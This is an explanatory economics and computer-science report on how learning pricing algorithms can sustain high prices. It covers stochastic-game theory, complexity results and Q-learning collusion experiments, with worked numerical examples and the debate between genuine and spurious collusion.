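*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) stresses that past play affects behaviour in a Markov perfect equilibrium only through the current state, so it matters which variables the state includes. Economists often include only those that directly affect current or future profits, such as stock, a convention associated with Maskin and Tirole. Under that convention the two-price market has a single state, and its only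 Markov perfect equilibrium is to price low forever. An analyst who leaves remembered prices out of the state rules out retaliation by assumption, even if the deployed agents store those prices.

Sometimes a past price does affect profits directly. In Maskin and Tirole's 1988 model, two sellers take turns changing their prices, so the rival's last price is still in force when a seller chooses its own. Strategies that respond to that price satisfy even the narrower convention, and some sustain prices close to the monopoly price.

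### From Shapley to a folk theorem

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the model, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the first general dynamic model of a game. He studied two players with directly opposed payoffs and finitely many states and actions. At every step the game had some chance of ending, which plays the same role as discounting. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, Shapley proved that any such game has a value, meaning an expected payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can stop it from exceeding. He also proved that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, and found a procedure for computing them. In discounted form, the value satisfies

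$$V(s) = \operatorname{val}_a\left[\, r(s,a) + \delta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

where $\operatorname{val}$ is the value of the one-round game in the brackets. One can start with any guess for $V$, solve the one-round game in each state, use the results as the next guess and repeat. Each pass reduces the largest possible error by at least the factor $\delta$, so the guesses converge to the only solution.

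Fink proved in 1964 that a discounted game with any finite number of players and general payoffs has an equilibrium in stationary strategies. His proof used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as Deng and colleagues explain. It does not provide an efficient way to find an equilibrium or establish how many there are.

Dutta's *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (1995) shows that these games can have many equilibria. If players are patient enough, subgame-perfect equilibria can approximate every feasible long-run average payoff that gives each player more than its minimax level. The theorem requires that neither the feasible long-run average payoffs nor the long-run minimax levels depend on the starting state. It also needs a condition like Fudenberg and Maskin's full dimensionality, so that players can punish one another separately. The bookshop game meets the first requirement because deliveries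 eventually refill both shelves from any starting point.

The theorem can fail when an action does permanent damage. Suppose that in the two-price market a price cut drives the rival out of business for good with probability $p$, and that the survivor then earns 0.531 per round on its own. If the rival stays, the harshest punishment available is to price low forever, which leaves the cheater with 0.223 per round. High prices can last only if

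$$0.337 \ge (1-\delta)\,0.368 + \delta\left[\,0.531\,p + 0.223\,(1-p)\right]$$

If $p$ is above about 0.37, no discount factor satisfies this condition (own arithmetic). A more patient seller cares more about both punishment and the prospect of having the market to itself. In repeated games patience makes high prices easier to sustain, but here it can make predation more attractive.

### Undercutting in booms

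The state may also change for reasons outside the sellers' control. In Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), demand varies at random from one round to the next, and sellers see the current demand before they set their prices. A boom raises the immediate profit from undercutting, but the punishment comes later, when demand will probably be back to normal.

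Suppose demand today is $k$ times its normal level. With permanent retaliation, sellers resist undercutting if

$$k\,(\pi^D - \pi^C) \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,L$$

where $\pi^D$ and $\pi^C$ are the profits from undercutting and from complying at normal demand, and $L$ is the average loss per round of punishment. Take two sellers that can charge any price and have a discount factor of 0.5. One day in ten, at random, five times as many customers arrive. Undercutting the monopoly price gains a seller 0.074 on a normal day and 0.371 on a busy one. If the sellers charged the monopoly price every day, the punishment would cost a cheater 0.160 whichever day it chose. The monopoly price is therefore sustainable on normal days but not on busy ones. To avoid cheating, the sellers must charge no more than about 1.77 on busy days while they charge 1.925 on the others (own arithmetic). They are still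 colluding on the busy days, but at a lower price.

This effect depends heavily on how patient the sellers are. At the discount factor of 0.95 that the standard simulations use, the monopoly price would survive any boom that occurs one day in ten, however large. The effect also depends on booms being brief. If busy days followed busy days forever, the punishment would grow along with the temptation, and the discount-factor threshold would return to 0.39. Haltiwanger and Harrington showed in 1991 that when demand follows a predictable cycle, collusion is hardest to sustain while demand is falling, because the punishment then comes when demand is lower.

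In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, price wars follow weak demand because firms cannot distinguish weak demand from cheating. Collusion is therefore compatible with prices that fall in either booms or slumps, depending on what the sellers can observe.

### Why nonzero-sum games are harder to solve

Shapley's procedure works because each state of a two-player zero-sum game has a single value. A nonzero-sum game may have several equilibria with very different payoffs. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three cars at an intersection, each of which can proceed or yield. In one equilibrium the second car yields and the others proceed, for payoffs of 5, −5 and 5. In another the first car always yields, the other two usually do, and all three receive between −9 and −10. If a state of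 a stochastic game contained this intersection, a procedure like Shapley's would need a rule for choosing which payoffs to carry back to earlier states. Deng and colleagues cite a result by Zinkevich and co-authors that value-iteration methods cannot in general find stationary equilibria of nonzero-sum stochastic games.

Computer scientists describe the difficulty using PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the entire class, and most researchers doubt that these exist. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-round game is PPAD-hard. Since a one-round game is a special case of a stochastic game, finding a Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-hard too. Deng and colleagues prove that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is in PPAD, so in this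 classification the changing state makes the problem no harder than the one-round version.

In one-round games, researchers can avoid the difficulty by looking for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is less demanding. In this equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends actions, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. Linear programming finds such an equilibrium quickly. But Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding one in a stochastic game is PPAD-hard if the strategies must be stationary and the equilibrium condition must hold in every state. This is true even with two players who take turns, a discount factor of one half and a fixed margin of error.

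The proof turns a circuit into a game. Each state belongs to one player with two actions, and the probability of choosing the first action represents a number between 0 and 1. The proof sets rewards and transitions so that, in equilibrium, this number must approximately equal the result of an operation on the numbers at other states, such as their sum or a comparison. The numbers can depend on one another in loops, so finding an equilibrium means solving the whole circuit at once, which is known to be PPAD-hard. Because only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous actions for a signal to coordinate, and the weaker equilibrium is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium.

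*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains hard without this turn-taking, even when a single player controls every transition, provided both players affect the rewards. It becomes easy if the other player alone determines the rewards.

A weaker version of the problem requires equilibrium only on average from the starting state. Both hardness results for this version with a fixed margin of error assume PCP-for-PPAD, a conjecture that the circuits stay hard to solve even if a small fraction of their gates may fail. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) report in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that a manuscript generated with an OpenAI model contains a claimed proof of a version of the conjecture. They know of no independent verification of the proof.

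These results concern the worst case and do not make every pricing game intractable. In the two-price market with remembered prices, each seller has only 16 deterministic strategies, so a computer can check all 256 pairs. With fifteen prices, there are 225 states and $15^{225}$ such strategies per seller. Even then, checking a proposed equilibrium is easy, because finding each seller's best reply to the other's fixed strategy is an ordinary single-agent problem. Calvano and colleagues rely on this when they test what their algorithms have learned.

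Strategies that may also depend on the round number are easier to compute. Discounting makes profits after a distant round negligible, so one can cut the game off there and use backward induction. But because the shortened game has a known last round, this method finds only the competitive equilibrium in the two-price market and misses every equilibrium that retaliation sustains.

### What a learning rival does to the environment

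A single agent whose actions change the state of its environment faces a Markov decision process, which Q-learning solves under suitable conditions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that an independent learner in a game faces such a process exactly when the other agents' strategies are fixed, and no longer does once they are learning too.

In the two-price market, suppose both sellers priced high last round. If B has not yet learned to respond to price cuts and always prices high, A does best by undercutting in every round, which earns a total of 7.36, compared with 6.75 for keeping its price high. If B has learned permanent retaliation, undercutting earns only 4.60 (own arithmetic). A's recorded state is the same in both cases. To make the future predictable from the present again, the state would have to include B's table of estimates, which A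 cannot see.

Guarantees for other learning algorithms do not fill this gap. In one-round games played repeatedly, algorithms whose regret vanishes bring average play to a coarse correlated equilibrium. But *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) notes that the classical model behind these algorithms is stateless, so an action affects only the current round's payoff. The model leaves out the loss of stock and a rival's later retaliation.

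Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a coarse correlated equilibrium in an unknown stochastic game, using strategies that depend on the round number. The data it needs grows only polynomially, though with the tenth power of the game's effective length. All the agents must also run the same procedure and share a source of random numbers, whereas competing sellers choose their software separately. Garrido-Merchán also points to impossibility results for uncoupled learning, in which no agent's rule uses the other agents' payoffs. No such rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game. If two shops know only their own profits, their programs must learn this way, so whether they settle on retaliation, low prices or neither depends on the details of how they learn.

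## How learning agents come to retaliate

Retaliation can keep prices high, but the theory of repeated games does not explain how learning agents would come to use it. To find out, researchers have let Q-learners compete in simulated markets and then examined their final strategies.

### The original experiment

The claim that independent learning programs teach themselves to punish price cuts comes mainly from the logit-market experiment of Calvano and colleagues, published in final form in 2020. Earlier simulations had produced high prices, but researchers had examined only the prices, not the strategies behind them.

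Two Q-learners choose among fifteen prices between 1.43 and 1.97, about four cents apart. Each remembers only the last round's prices and has a discount factor of 0.95. In the main version the learning rate is 0.15, and the probability of a random price in round $t$ is $e^{-\beta t}$, with $\beta$ set to 0.000004. That probability falls to two-thirds after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million (own arithmetic). The decline is slow so that random choices alone update each of an algorithm's 3,375 estimates about 20 times.

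Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and nearly all settled. Settling took between 400,000 and several million rounds, depending on the amount of exploration, and averaged 850,000 rounds at mid-range settings. In the main version, the average profit index after settling was 0.85. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of either rate.

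In about half of the sessions, each algorithm's pricing was a best response to the other's final strategy. Averaged over all sessions, the algorithms missed only 0.2% of the profit they could have earned. They did less well in situations that no longer arose, and their strategies rarely formed a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Both sellers charged the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. The rest ended with unequal prices or with price cycles, mostly two rounds long.

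The algorithms set almost competitive prices when retaliation could not work. Without memory of past prices, they earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid would explain. With memory but a discount factor of 0.35, the index was 0.16, of which the grid alone could account for about 0.12. This makes it less likely that the high prices in the main experiment came from a general failure to learn.

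### A forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of sellers that had settled, overrode one seller's price for a single round, and then let both strategies continue. The table shows the average response in sessions that had settled at 1.78, the most common shared price. The profits are this report's own calculations from the demand formula.

| Round | A's price | B's price | A's profit |
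|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| 1 | 1.58 (forced) | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| 2 | about 1.55 | about 1.55 | 0.254 |
| 3 to about 7 | rising | rising | rising |
| Later | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |

A gains 0.032 in the first round and loses 0.069 in the second, so it is already worse off before prices start to recover. Over the whole episode, the cut lowers A's discounted profit by about 3%. Across all sessions, the punishment made the one-round cut with the largest immediate gain unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

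B's response was about the same whatever the size of A's cut. When A cut its price by only four cents, to 1.74, both sellers dropped to about 1.55 in the next round. Prices might also dip and recover if the two strategies simply drifted back to their resting point after a disturbance, but then prices would not first move further away from it. B's last price was still high when A set its round 2 price, so A would not have gone so low unless its strategy had adapted to B's coming cut.

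The punishment is milder than the theory allows, since prices stay above the competitive 1.47, and Calvano and colleagues never observed permanent retaliation. During learning, each algorithm keeps making random price cuts. A pair that retaliated permanently would be stuck at low prices until both happened to try higher ones, so strategies that restore high prices after a disturbance do better. In 92% of sessions, the sellers returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible pairs of previous prices.

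### How trial and error can produce retaliation

Neither algorithm is programmed to punish. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains how two Q-learners that always defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might begin to cooperate. While both defect, each keeps earning a low payoff, so its estimate of the value of defecting falls. If that estimate drops below the estimate for cooperating at about the same time for both agents, they both cooperate, and the higher payoff gives them a reason to do it again.

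In the two-price market, the same process can also create a punishment. Suppose A and B have explored for so long that their estimates reflect a rival that prices at random. Against such a rival, a low price earns 0.295 per round on average, so pricing low forever is worth 5.909 at a discount factor of 0.95. Pricing high once and low from then on is worth 5.841. These values are the same whatever the last prices were, because a random rival does not react to them. Both sellers now stop exploring and choose the price with the higher estimate, while still updating their estimates at a learning rate of 0.15. Both priced low in the last round. The table shows some of the rounds that follow, and the estimates are identical for A and B (own arithmetic).

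| Round | Last prices | Estimate for high | Estimate for low | New prices | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both low | 5.841 | 5.909 | Both low | Low: 5.898 |
| 7 | Both low | 5.841 | 5.845 | Both low | Low: 5.835 |
| 8 | Both low | 5.841 | 5.835 | Both high | High: 5.858 |
| 9 | Both high | 5.841 | 5.909 | Both low | Low: 5.891 |
| 10 | Both low | 5.858 | 5.835 | Both high | High: 5.869 |
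| 23 | Both high | 5.841 | 5.842 | Both low | Low: 5.838 |
| 25 | Both high | 5.841 | 5.838 | Both high | High: 5.848 |

In the first seven rounds, each seller earns 0.223, less than the 0.295 it expected from a low price. The estimate for pricing low after low prices therefore falls by about 0.01 per round, and in round 8 both sellers try the high price. Each earns 0.337, and the estimate for the high price rises.

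In round 9, the last prices were high. In that situation, each seller's estimate is still higher for a low price, so both cut, and neither gains from undercutting the other. They alternate between low and high prices until round 24. By then, eight joint cuts have pushed the estimate for cutting after high prices below the estimate for staying high. From round 25 on, both keep their prices high, and the estimated value of doing so rises towards 6.75.

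The sellers have not undercut one another since exploration stopped, so their estimates for the round after an undercut are unchanged and still favour the low price. If A now cuts its price once, both sellers price low in the next round and high in the round after that. A gains 0.030 in the round when it cuts its price and loses 0.114 in the next. This is the one-round punishment strategy, although neither seller learned it by punishing the other. They stopped pricing low in the two situations where low prices earned less than they had estimated, and kept pricing low in the others.

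The punishment also deters undercutting more reliably over time. After 25 rounds at the high price, A's estimate for staying high is about 6.00. If A then undercut, its estimate for undercutting would rise only from 5.84 to 5.86, still below 6.00, so it would not undercut again.

The example depends on both sellers switching to the high price in the same round. If A alone had tried it in round 8, A would have earned 0.118, its estimate for the high price would have fallen to 5.825, and it would have returned to the low price. Kasberger and colleagues likewise present their account only as a possibility. Learning can also stop halfway. In rounds 8 to 24, the sellers follow what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, in which a player cooperates only after both players have defected. This was the most common strategy in their experiment when the payoff from cooperation was highest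 and players were patient, even though a rival can easily exploit it. Some critics conclude that the apparent punishments are artefacts of poor learning.

### Patience, memory and the number of sellers

Calvano and colleagues changed the features of their market one at a time. The table gives the average profit index in each case.

| Market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Main version | 0.85 |
| Discount factor 0.35 | 0.16 |
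| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| One seller's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| 100 prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Moderate random changes in demand | 0.80 |
| Larger random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| A further seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

Greater patience mostly raises the index, as the theory predicts. But the index starts to fall well before the discount factor drops to 0.40, where permanent retaliation would stop working. It also rises slightly at the lowest discount factors, which no theory of collusion explains. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower discount factor makes the algorithm overwrite old information faster and so learn less well.

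More sellers make collusion harder because undercutting becomes more tempting and each algorithm has more to learn. Its table grows from 3,375 estimates with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. When the three-seller algorithms explored more and learned more slowly, the index rose from 0.64 to about 0.75, so part of the apparent benefit of a third competitor came from insufficient training.

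Differences in cost reduced collusion only a little. The algorithms still coordinated, but they divided the gains in favour of the less efficient seller, which reduces the total gain. Random entry and exit reduced collusion most. Fewer than 10% of sessions reached an equilibrium, and punishments became so mild that undercutting was often profitable.

Longer memory does not reliably help agents learn to cooperate. Kasberger and colleagues let their agents remember one, two or three rounds and found that patience and the reward for cooperation mattered far more than memory length. A longer memory makes more strategies available, possibly including better punishments, but it also multiplies the number of situations in which the agent has to learn what to do.

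These tests each change only one feature of the simple market, so they do not show how much collusion would survive several complications at once. Calvano and colleagues also note that they did not test a market where a seller's costs change for reasons its rivals cannot see. A rival would then have to work out whether a price cut was a response to lower costs or an attempt to undercut.

### Taking turns and hidden prices

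Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had Q-learners take turns setting prices, as the sellers do in Maskin and Tirole's 1988 model. When few prices were available, the algorithms often settled on a constant high price. With more prices, they more often ended up in cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one raised its price sharply and the process began again. Average profits remained above the competitive level even when prices cycled.

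Taking turns to set prices may itself make coordination easier, because a seller that raises its price cannot immediately reverse the increase. Calvano and colleagues doubt that turn-taking is a good model of software that can change prices at any moment, and they had their algorithms choose prices simultaneously.

In both experiments, sellers could see each other's prices. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues placed Q-learners that could not see their rivals' prices in a version of Green and Porter's market, and they still colluded when given enough time to learn. Their price wars were harshest at the start and then faded. Agents can therefore learn to retaliate without directly observing a rival's actions.

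### Are algorithms better at colluding than people?

People also collude tacitly, so the effect of algorithms depends on how well people would have colluded in the same market. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compares algorithms with people in a market for identical products, where 60 simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is at most 4. Sellers have no costs and choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and Werner takes 1 as the competitive price. The people played three games against changing opponents, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

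| Average market price | People, first game | People, third game | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.14 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three sellers | 1.57 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

In this market, profit is proportional to price, so I calculate that the third-game figures for two sellers correspond to a profit index of about 0.61 for people and 0.99 for algorithms. With three sellers, the algorithms beat only inexperienced players. Adding a third seller lowered the algorithms' prices far more than people's prices.

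Kasberger and colleagues reached a less alarming result with the prisoner's dilemma. They compared people with algorithms in twelve versions of the game, combining four discount factors with three rewards for mutual cooperation. When the algorithms used the learning settings of the original pricing experiment, people cooperated more in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In one version with a discount factor of 0.75, people cooperated about 60% of the time and algorithms less than 1%.

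The amount of training explains much of the difference between the two studies. Werner chose the learning parameters that produced the best-performing strategies. With two sellers, these parameters reduce exploration so slowly that it takes about 460 million rounds for the share of random prices to fall to 1% (own arithmetic). When Kasberger and colleagues gave their algorithms about 50 times as much exploration, the algorithms overtook people at a discount factor of 0.95 and the two higher rewards, though by less than four percentage points. They did worse than before in several less favourable settings. Extensively trained Q-learners can thus outperform people at tacit collusion when cooperation is easy to sustain, but not in difficult settings.

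People and algorithms also used different strategies. People mostly cooperated through tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation. Werner's best two-seller algorithms all learned win-stay-lose-shift, the game theorists' name for the one-round punishment in the worked example. Kasberger and colleagues also found it among their algorithms, along with win-shift-lose-shift, while people played neither.

### The speed objection

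If a round lasts one hour, the 850,000 rounds of the original experiment take 97 years. With five-minute rounds, they would still take eight (own arithmetic). Each round must be long enough for customers to respond to a price, so that the seller can learn what it earned. Frick uses one hour because German petrol stations in an earlier study changed their prices about once an hour.

The length of a round also affects what the discount factor means. A seller that multiplies future profit by 0.95 for every hour of delay values tomorrow's profit at only 29% of today's, which makes it more impatient than any real firm. An hourly discount factor closer to 1 would be more realistic, but Q-learning is known to work badly at such values, and Calvano and colleagues saw the profit index fall.

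They reply that their algorithms earned profits above the competitive level long before their strategies settled. They also attribute the slow learning to Q-learning itself, which revises only one estimate per round, so a result at a price of 1.70 does not change the estimate for 1.74.

Frick tests whether a more modern method, soft actor-critic learning, is faster. One neural network estimates the value of each price, and another uses those estimates to choose prices. Each update draws on 128 stored rounds and also changes the estimates for prices near those charged in them. The agents can choose any price in a continuous range and learn how much to experiment in each situation. They maximise average profit, so they need no discount factor.

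Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 rounds, each equivalent to just under six years at one hour per round. He then forced each agent in turn to make the most profitable one-round price cut. The earlier 36% figure is the share of these tests in which the cut left the agent no better off, although Frick's abstract describes it as a share of simulations. In those tests, the rival typically punished the cut for one round, and prices then climbed back.

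The faster learning produced much weaker collusion. The average profit index was about 0.30, compared with 0.85 for Q-learning, and Frick puts the index for random prices at 0.40. The share of unprofitable cuts is also hard to interpret by itself, because it was 41% after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A cut from such a price gains little even if nobody retaliates, so a pair can pass the test without colluding.

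Frick shows that retaliation can emerge in years instead of a century, but only in some runs and in a market where costs, demand and the set of competitors stay fixed for six years. When the original experiment tested entry and exit, the additional seller stayed for an average of either 1,000 or 10,000 rounds, which is six weeks or 14 months at one hour per round. Entry and exit at these intervals weakened collusion considerably. Frick also mentions a different deep-learning method that reached an index above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months, but it priced high whatever the rival did and didn't retaliate.

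### Training in private, then meeting strangers

A firm could avoid the wait by training its algorithm in a simulation before using it. The training would be quick, since a session of the original experiment takes a few seconds to compute. But the firm would need a good model of its market and stand-ins for its rivals. The usual stand-ins are copies of the algorithm or other learners of the same kind, a method called self-play.

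Calvano and colleagues tested how well such training carries over by pairing their fully trained algorithms with new partners. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. As the algorithms kept learning, without random exploration, the index rose again and settled somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Earlier training therefore did not enable the algorithms to collude with new partners immediately, but it helped them learn to do so faster.

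Two strategies that aim for the same high price can still fail to sustain it when paired. Suppose that in the two-price market A uses the one-round punishment and B retaliates permanently. Prices stay high until one of them cuts its price by accident. Both then price low for a round, after which A returns to the high price but B stays low. Having been undercut, A prices low in the next round and then tries the high price again. This cycle repeats unless further learning ends it. A's profit alternates between 0.223 and 0.118, and the profit index is about 0.09 (own arithmetic).

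Werner tried to minimise this problem by favouring algorithms whose strategies did well after any combination of prices in the previous round. He then stopped their learning and had them play against people. Two such algorithms had kept the market price at 3.97, but one algorithm and one person averaged 2.61, which was not significantly different from the 2.48 that two people averaged over all three games.

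With three sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm lowered the average price from 1.86 to 1.32, although the evidence for this drop is weaker. The algorithm's strategy may explain the drop. It charges 4 only if all sellers charged 4 or all charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise almost always charges 1, so two people who settle on a price of 3 face a rival that keeps undercutting them. With two algorithms and one person, the average price rose to 2.48, since two of the three sellers followed the same rule.

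Firms could also train their algorithms against a changing set of partners. When Kasberger and colleagues trained algorithms this way in larger groups, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and permanent retaliation, which had been almost absent, became the main cooperative strategy. The algorithms still cooperated less than people did. Evidence from algorithms that spend years with the same partner may therefore be a poor guide to how they would retaliate in a market where rivals enter and leave.

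## How prices rise without retaliation: learning errors and one-sided commitment

Learning agents without memory cannot punish a price cut, yet in several experiments they ended up charging high prices because they misjudged what a cut would earn. High prices can also arise without either seller making a mistake, if one commits to a pricing strategy and the other adapts to it.

### A price cut that nobody tests

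A Q-learner without memory keeps one estimate for each price. If it also gives no weight to future profits, each estimate is a guess at the profit per round from that price. In the two-price market, an agent that learned these profits correctly would always choose the low price.

Suppose that A and B both start with estimates that are too high, 0.400 for the high price and 0.440 for the low one. In each round they charge the price with the higher estimate, then move that estimate 15% of the way towards the profit they earned, which is 0.337 if both price high and 0.223 if both price low. Programmers call starting with such high estimates optimistic initialisation and use it as a substitute for random exploration. Each price earns less than the agent estimated, so the agent moves on to another. The table shows some of the rounds, with estimates that are the same for both sellers (own arithmetic).

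| Round | Estimate for high | Estimate for low | Both charge | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.440 | Low | Low: 0.407 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.407 | Low | Low: 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.380 | High | High: 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.376 | 0.380 | Low | Low: 0.356 |
| 12 | 0.355 | 0.356 | Low | Low: 0.336 |
| 13 | 0.355 | 0.336 | High | High: 0.352 |

From round 13 on, both sellers always price high. Their estimate for the high price falls towards 0.337, so it never reaches 0.336. Their estimate for the low price is out of date because it comes from four rounds in which the rival also priced low. Undercutting would now earn 0.368, but each seller updates only the estimate for the price it charged, so the low-price estimate is never corrected.

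This can happen even when the sellers have different starting points. Once both charge the high price in the same round while their estimates for the low price are below 0.337, neither ever changes its price again. They can also get stuck at the low price, if both charge it while their estimates for the high price are below 0.223. Which happens first depends on the order in which they try the prices.

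*Learning to Charge More* proves a similar result for Q-learners that remember the last round's prices. All estimates start at zero, and during an exploration phase the sellers choose prices with higher estimates more often. The proof uses the case where every seller happens to charge the high price in every round of that phase. When exploration ends, the estimates for undercutting are still zero, so nobody undercuts. The probability of this sequence is a lower bound on the probability that high prices lock in.

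The bound can be very small. With two sellers, two prices and ten rounds of exploration, each seller picks the high price with a probability of at least one half per round, so the guaranteed chance that both pick it in all ten rounds is only about one in a million (own arithmetic). Many other sequences of choices also end at the high price, so the true probability of ending there is higher, but the proof does not show by how much. The same proof applies equally well to the competitive price.

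Better exploration helps but does not always solve the problem. *Learning to Charge More* traces its mechanism to a 1974 model by Rothschild, in which even a seller that experiments optimally may settle on the wrong price. It also cites Abada and Lambin (2023), who attribute the seemingly collusive prices of independent Q-learners to imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) explain in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that the algorithms in this line of work store too little information to encode threats and reach high prices only when their ability to explore is limited.

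### Mistakes that both sellers make together

To see whether a single random test breaks the lock-in, suppose that A tries the low price once, long after round 13. A earns 0.368, and its estimate for the low price rises to 0.341, just above its 0.337 for the high price. B earns only 0.118 in that round, so its estimate for the high price drops to 0.305 and it switches to the low price as well. The table shows the following rounds (own arithmetic).

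| Rounds after the test | A charges | B charges | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low (test) | High | 0.368 |
| 1 | Low | Low | 0.223 |
| 2 | High | Low | 0.118 |
| 3 and 4 | Low | Low | 0.223 |
| 5 onwards | High | High | 0.337 |

Once both price low, each learns again that a low price earns 0.223, and after a few rounds both return to the high price. A second test would then be less tempting, because A's estimate for the low price has fallen to 0.295 and one good result would lift it only to 0.306. Neither seller remembers any past price, although to an outsider this looks like a price cut, a brief punishment and a reconciliation. Freezing the estimates would reveal the difference, because sellers with a learned punishment would still react to a forced price cut and these two would not.

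Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this kind of pattern spontaneous coupling. They study memoryless learners in a prisoner's dilemma, where the agents should learn to defect. With moderate exploration, the agents alternate between phases of cooperation and phases of defection. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) notes that Banchio and Mantegazza found an exact formula for the time spent in each phase when both agents explore equally often.

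Banchio and Mantegazza trace the coupling to uneven learning. An agent that explores little updates its estimate for its favourite action almost every round but rarely updates the others, so its view of the alternatives is out of date. They show that this unevenness generally produces coupling in a prisoner's dilemma for a broad class of learning algorithms. They also prove that coupling cannot occur if an agent learns about all its actions at the same rate.

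An agent can achieve this by also working out what its other prices would have earned. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) calls this synchronous learning, and calls learning only from the price charged asynchronous learning. In the two-price market, synchronous learning removes the error from any starting point. Whatever B charges, A calculates that the low price would have earned more, so its estimate for the low price eventually overtakes its estimate for the high price and stays ahead. In the paper's simulations, synchronous learning could lead to competitive prices, and asynchronous learning to prices close to the monopoly level. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, reports this contrast for algorithms that give no weight to future profits.

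The remedy requires extra information. A bookshop that charged 1.925 knows how many books it sold, but not how many it would have sold at 1.473. To calculate that, its program needs the rival's current price and a model of demand. The choice between the two learning methods therefore depends partly on what the seller can observe.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

These results cast doubt on the original pricing experiment, since its Q-learners were also asynchronous. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who ran that experiment, replied in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023). They call collusion genuine if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains the high prices, and spurious if the algorithms are merely missing an opportunity to earn more. To tell the two apart, they remove the conditions that genuine collusion needs and check whether prices fall.

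The simulations used a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Without memory, algorithms that explored at random almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Algorithms that relied on optimistic initialisation ended at much higher prices. With a memory of one round, the optimistic algorithms still set high prices when the discount factor was close to zero, too low for any punishment to deter them from undercutting. The algorithms that explored at random priced competitively when they were impatient and earned more than 80% of monopoly profit when they were patient enough. They also punished forced price cuts.

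Calvano and colleagues conclude that spurious collusion comes from a particular way of exploring. They cite a textbook in which Sutton and Barto warn against optimistic initialisation in changing environments. A market with a learning rival is such an environment. They also object that synchronous algorithms need information about the market and so do not learn entirely by themselves. They add that synchronous algorithms in Asker and colleagues' simulations still learned genuine collusion where it was feasible. A similar division may exist in finance. The Decoder's *AI trading bots can independently learn to coordinate for higher profits* reports that simulated trading agents developed two types of collusive behaviour depending on market conditions.

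The reply shows that retaliation accounts for high prices on average, but not that it does so in every run. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) tests this in the same two-price market used as the example here. With two prices, one can check every pair of strategies, and only three pairs are equilibria. The table lists them and shows where 1,000 simulations with random exploration and a discount factor of 0.95 ended.

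| Final strategies | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both use the one-round punishment | 41% |
| Both retaliate permanently | 2.4% |
| Both always price low | 3.6% |
| No equilibrium | About 53% |

Both sellers priced high about 75% of the time, so a substantial part of the high prices was not supported by a collusive equilibrium. Reducing exploration more slowly raised the share of collusive equilibria, but only to 55%.

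Den Boer and colleagues also question the forced price cut as a test. Suppose that after A undercuts B, both sellers price low for one round and then return to the high price, but when B undercuts A, A keeps its price high. If a test forces A to cut its price, B responds with a low price and A loses money on the episode. Yet these strategies are not an equilibrium, because B could undercut A in every round without any response. Seeing one seller punished is therefore not enough to establish an equilibrium. Forcing each seller in turn to cut its price would reveal the problem, since A would not punish B's cut.

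Their other objections concern whether a firm would use Q-learning at all. With a discount factor of 0.95, profit earned after round 165 makes up less than 0.1% of a seller's discounted profit, but the original algorithms took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. During the first 165 rounds, the algorithms price almost entirely at random. Random pricing earns 0.280 per round, more than the competitive 0.223, because most of the fifteen prices are above the competitive price. If the fifteen prices were spread evenly around the competitive price, random pricing would earn only 0.172.

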